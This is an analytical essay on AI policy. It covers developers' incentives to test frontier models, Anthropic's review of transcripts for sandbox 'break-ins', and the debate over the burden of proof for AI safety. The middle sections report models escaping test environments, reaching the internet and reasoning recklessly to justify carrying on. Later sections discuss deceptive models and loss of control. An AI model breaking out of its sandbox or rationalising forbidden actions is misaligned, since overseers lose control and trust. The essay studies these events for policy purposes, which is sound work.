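Developers reported tests in all 15 cases with a threshold, but in only three of the five without one. If the two cases without reported tests were randomly distributed among the 20, both would lack a threshold only about 5% of the time. However, both concern manipulation, so they are closer to one observation than two, and the 5% figure overstates the evidence for a pattern.

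The lack of a good test could also be the cause of a missing threshold rather than the result, because OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure.

OpenAI's history is more informative. Under its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger and rated models on it in its system cards. It removed that category in April 2025, and a year later the institute found no manipulation test for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have dropped the tests because nothing depended on them any more, or it may have dropped both the category and the tests because it had come to think the danger was less severe.

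Bringing a category back hasn't restored the ratings. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework for Californian and European rules, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for manipulation, loss of control, hacking and weapons. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the models it had released since, including GPT-6 Astra.

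OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had published results for hacking and weapons under its older framework, so for those dangers mainly the tier label was missing. The Midas Project, which made the complaint, pointed out that the older framework did not assess loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards, so a model without a tier doesn't trigger any of them.

Anthropic's tests are the best evidence against a simple link between rules and testing. The company had no threshold for hacking, but its tests of Opus 4.7 included 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing software vulnerabilities. It also tested whether the model could run campaigns to suppress votes or polarise a country. Hacking tests have commercial uses, since the same skills help a model find and fix flaws in customers' software, but the manipulation tests are harder to explain that way.

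Developers sometimes drop tests that would have reassured people. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-screening test as unreliable, even though Mythos 5.1 scored low on it and a company looking for excuses would want to keep that result. Google left two of seven tasks out of a test of AI research skills because they needed internet access. This narrowed the test, but there is no sign that Google was trying to avoid learning the result.

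The lack of trials with human participants is more worrying. The institute says no company ran one to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, although its table lists preliminary laboratory results for Google, apparently from work on an earlier Gemini model. The incentives are weak here, because most leading developers already apply safeguards against biological weapons. Such trials are also slow and expensive, so their absence doesn't show that developers are afraid of the result.

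### Anthropic's search for break-ins

PBS reports that Anthropic's first search for break-ins, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts, was a response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made the findings public and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. No rule set a deadline for the search, and the results were bound to embarrass the company.

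The search used an AI agent to find the relevant files, and the agent missed those containing the fourth break-in, from January. After discovering this, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

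Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search worked. But a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which makes them an easier test than incidents nobody had noticed.

In July, Anthropic said that the break-ins were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later published a less flattering explanation, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it published the full transcript of the worst case.

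A company determined to stay ignorant would be unlikely to have done all this. However, Anthropic began the search only after a competitor's disclosure, and the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A gap in Anthropic's biological-misuse filters lasted even longer. Preparing for METR's outside review brought the fourth case to light. The search was probably cheap compared with a laboratory trial, because Anthropic already had the transcripts and could use its own model to read them.

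The episode is good evidence that a developer will investigate after an alarm, even when the findings are likely to look bad, but much weaker evidence about what developers do when nothing has gone wrong.

### Innocent reasons for not testing

Many gaps have ordinary causes. People who spoke to Reuel and colleagues mentioned a shortage of research staff, a lack of meaningful tests and the time it takes to design new ones. Even a well-funded developer may not know what to test. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its limits. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

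Time pressure is harder to classify as avoidance. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Outside testers may have needed longer than the schedule allowed, but OpenAI set that schedule and chose to let staff use the model before the testing was finished.

Some tests are dangerous in themselves. A developer testing whether its model can design a weapon may have to produce part of the design, and publishing the details could help an attacker. Meta ran its most sensitive biology and chemistry tests on an isolated computer cluster, without giving the model external tools. This was a sensible precaution, but the institute describes the results as a lower bound, since a real attacker could give the model those tools.

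A developer can also have both an innocent reason and a convenient one for not running a test. If the test is expensive, unreliable and likely to produce unfavourable results, the developer can honestly cite the expense and unreliability, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have paid for the test if it had expected favourable results.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the rules on how much AI developers test. The experiments show that the chance to stay ignorant can change people's behaviour, but they didn't vary the penalty for ignorance or involve companies. REACH and the old American law differed in many ways besides their treatment of missing data. The comparisons between AI developers have the same problem, because companies with stricter frameworks also tend to have larger safety teams, more money and more public scrutiny.

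## Who should bear the burden of proof?

A developer can test its model thoroughly and still not know whether it is dangerous. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it must then hold the model back or add safeguards, but it can go ahead if the burden falls on the government or the developer's critics.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker, from the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence. The fiercest disputes over frontier AI are about the burden of persuasion. There is much more agreement that developers should produce evidence.

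### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say which mistake is worse.

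They trace the dilemma to two causes. Researchers can't yet reliably explain a model's outputs or trust tests to predict how it will behave after release. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what went wrong during training. More research would help with the first problem, but disclosure could ease the second right away. Competition makes both worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

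A UN scientific panel reached a similar view in July 2026, warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This warning applies most to sudden, irreversible harms. A regulator can count the cases in which a model gives bad medical advice and then step in, but may not get a second chance with a pandemic.

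### The case for making developers show safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points out that in high-risk industries with mature safety rules, "the burden of proof is on the developer or manufacturer". A nuclear reactor's designers, for example, must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Under its proposal for AI, a regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and developers would have to show that their risk was below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, but it doesn't specify whether that is per model or per year. If it is per model, the risk adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a hundred models.

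Their best argument is that poor understanding is itself a source of risk. They quote physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had behaved in ways the designers didn't expect. Earlier flights had survived this, but that didn't guarantee the next one would. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine straight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

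Developers are also best placed to supply the proof, because they have the most information about their models and much of the expertise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the requirement could encourage companies to release models in phases and compete to make the best safety case. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), the chair of the international safety report complained that AI companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

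Nobody knows what a convincing proof of safety would look like. *Taking control* (2023) proposes banning development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Testing alone can't provide that evidence. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 attempts.

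Wasil and colleagues would therefore also accept evidence about a model's internal workings, its training and the company's safety practices. In one proposed test, a developer would have to distinguish deceptive models from honest ones with identical outputs by examining only their internal workings. But in 2024 they knew of no finding from research on models' internal workings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

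### The case for requiring evidence of harm

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much risk open models add to what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. They call this marginal risk. Open models are those whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download.

The framework has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and who might carry it out, then assesses what risk and defences exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could handle any added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

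Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated searches for software flaws. They published the finding about software flaws in February 2024, long before OpenAI rated a model Critical for hacking, and they expected such risks to change as models improved.

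The paper says governments can consider further measures once there is less uncertainty and the marginal risks are "shown to be significant enough to warrant concern". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. The paper also acknowledges that its framework doesn't account for unknown unknowns or weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader defence of this position. It argues that a government has no right to restrict liberty because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are controversial in this sense, because they can't be calculated from records of similar events, like the risk of a car accident, or from a precise model, like the odds in poker. Forecasters'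 guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

Restrictions may also achieve little. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that limits on who can have advanced AI gain a few months at most, because open models are close behind the leading ones. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to withstand attacks from any source. For example, DNA manufacturers could screen their orders better. They also recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

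This position looks weaker on loss of control than on misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system that took its instructions too literally to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an industry group called the Chamber of Progress dismissed a Californian safety bill in 2024 as "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened two years later. They caused no catastrophe, but they show that dangerous behaviour can get past the early checks.

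### Letting the burden depend on the stakes

A compromise is to demand more proof of safety when the possible harm is severe or permanent, and less when the safeguards are very costly. Bengio and colleagues say that governments dealing with AI risks want to "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favours requiring safety cases when a product poses high risk, the rule covers few developers, and those developers can afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan also vary the burden of proof, wanting stronger justification for a measure that is precautionary, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.

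Suppose a safeguard costs C, a disaster would cost H, and the safeguard would prevent a share s of disasters. In the basic calculation, the safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is greater than C ÷ (s × H).

The formula leaves out reversibility. Suppose a trial will show next year whether a model is dangerous. A developer that adds filters now can switch them off if the result is reassuring, having wasted the money it spent on them that year, but a developer that publishes the weights now can't get them back if the result is alarming. An irreversible step therefore needs more proof than the formula implies, especially if better evidence is coming.

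### Cheap filters and a halt to development

The numbers in this table are invented. The first two rows are about a model that might help novices make biological weapons, and the others are about a model that might escape human control.

| Safeguard | Cost | Cost of the disaster | Share prevented | Worth it if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on biology conversations | $40 million | $1 trillion | 50% | 0.008% |
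| The same filters, when an unfiltered open model is nearly as good | $40 million | $1 trillion | 5% | 0.08% |
| All developers stop for a year | $500 billion | $100 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| One developer stops for a year | $50 billion | $100 trillion | 0.5% | 10% |

Suppose experts' estimates of each danger range from 0.1% to 10%. All of these experts should support the filters, even if an open model makes the filters much less useful, so nobody has to settle whose estimate is right. The same experts would be split over a one-year halt by all developers, and hardly any would support a halt by only one developer. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the estimates are unreliable is therefore much stronger against a halt than against filters.

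Supporters of affirmative safety would require the filters, and might still block the release if the developer couldn't show that the remaining risk was low enough. Supporters of the marginal-risk approach could welcome filters that a company chose to add, but they would want more evidence than the inconclusive laboratory trial of novices before a law required them. They might prefer screening DNA orders, which also helps against people who use open models or no AI. Society can use both filters and screening, and relying on screening alone would be risky if models learn to design DNA that gets past it.

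For an open model, there may be no reliable safeguard with only minor drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can train away a model's protections once they have the weights. The only reliable precaution is then to withhold the weights, which sacrifices the benefits of openness for research and competition. People can therefore seriously disagree about whether an unknown justifies withholding an open model, even if the same unknown would justify a precaution for a closed one.

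The positions differ most when the only safeguard is to stop development. *Taking control* would bar developers that can't demonstrate safety from running dangerous projects. Nobody knows how to demonstrate it, so the halt could last indefinitely. If governments instead wait for proof of harm, they might not get conclusive evidence that people can lose control of an AI system until it has happened.

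The sliding scale doesn't settle the question, because its answer depends on numbers that nobody can measure. If someone values the harm from human extinction at $10 quadrillion instead of $100 trillion, the risk needed to justify a general halt falls from 5% to 0.05%. The share of that risk a halt would prevent is just as uncertain. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone partly because it feared that less careful companies would then set the pace. If that made a disaster more likely, no estimate of the danger would justify pausing alone.

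Developers can also slow down without stopping. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. A partial slowdown is less disruptive than a halt, so it takes less evidence to justify.

### When a demand for evidence causes delay

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They proposed four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions in society. There is a good case for this programme, because a bad law can be hard to repeal and a government with a blueprint could act faster once the evidence arrived.

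In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it.

Their larger worry comes from history. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change called for more research while the damage continued. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

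These cases show that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but they don't show that everyone who makes one is stalling. A demand is more likely to be sincere if the person making it says what evidence would be enough and supports collecting it. Kapoor and colleagues do both, setting out six steps and calling for government-funded research that is independent of developers. But even a sincere demand can cause a long delay. The laboratory trial of novices ended in August 2025, but its results came out only in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models.

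Casper and colleagues would divide the burden according to the type of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, reporting risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

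Developers might fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A badly designed duty to disclose can discourage testing, so the process rules need to require testing as well as disclosure.

The camps come closest on the burden of production, where they can agree while still disagreeing about what should happen if the evidence is inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", and they say transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help however AI develops. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats gathering evidence as a complement to other policies, such as encouraging insurance, not a substitute for them. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor served together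 in the writing group for the 2026 international report.

### Is precaution self-defeating?

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protecting people from serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the classic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes his warning that the principle could be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, releasing a model might enable an attack, but blocking it might delay a medical treatment, so both would be forbidden if the mere possibility of serious harm were enough to forbid an action.

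The objection is sound against a principle that applies to every possible harm. It also works against people who want to ignore unproven dangers from AI but count unproven losses from regulating it. The dangers and the losses are both guesses, and a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard.

One reply is to reserve precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself proposed a narrower principle against catastrophe. Patients may die waiting for a delayed treatment, but a government can still approve it later, whereas nobody can reverse human extinction. Limiting precaution in this way helps a government choose only if the catastrophic risks are mostly on one side. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that concentrating AI in a few hands could make a catastrophe more likely by creating single points of failure. If they are right, a government can't use precaution to choose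 between the options without comparing how likely each disaster is.

They recommend looking for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. Better DNA screening meets that test because it is useful whether or not AI helps novices, but stopping development fails it because that would be a very expensive mistake if the danger were imaginary.

### Evidence before verification

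In September 2026, Cotra argued that people were discussing how to verify developers' safety claims before there was enough evidence to decide what the claims should be. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence" about the risk of losing control of AI. The industry could then develop shared technical standards, which someone would have to enforce.

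Investigators would form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra gives METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example, though METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code. Publication would let companies copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work elsewhere. It would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and make it easier to spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company.

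This creates a problem for all three positions. A regulator that demanded proof of safety today would have no agreed standard for judging it, and would have to reject every case or rely on its own opinion. Those who demand proof of marginal risk face a different problem, because the evidence is often inside the companies and outsiders can't provide it unless the companies disclose it. A sliding scale requires estimates of what safeguards would cost, which OpenAI, for example, didn't publish in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

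*Total research transparency would be nice* discusses a much more radical version, in which everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. That would make it easier to write and enforce rules, but would also reveal training methods to competitors and attackers. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some commercial secrets.

Gathering the evidence will take time, and models will keep improving in the meantime. Cotra thinks companies should take precautions without waiting for agreed standards. Cotra says they should keep slowing down on their own as needed, and that they could do more.
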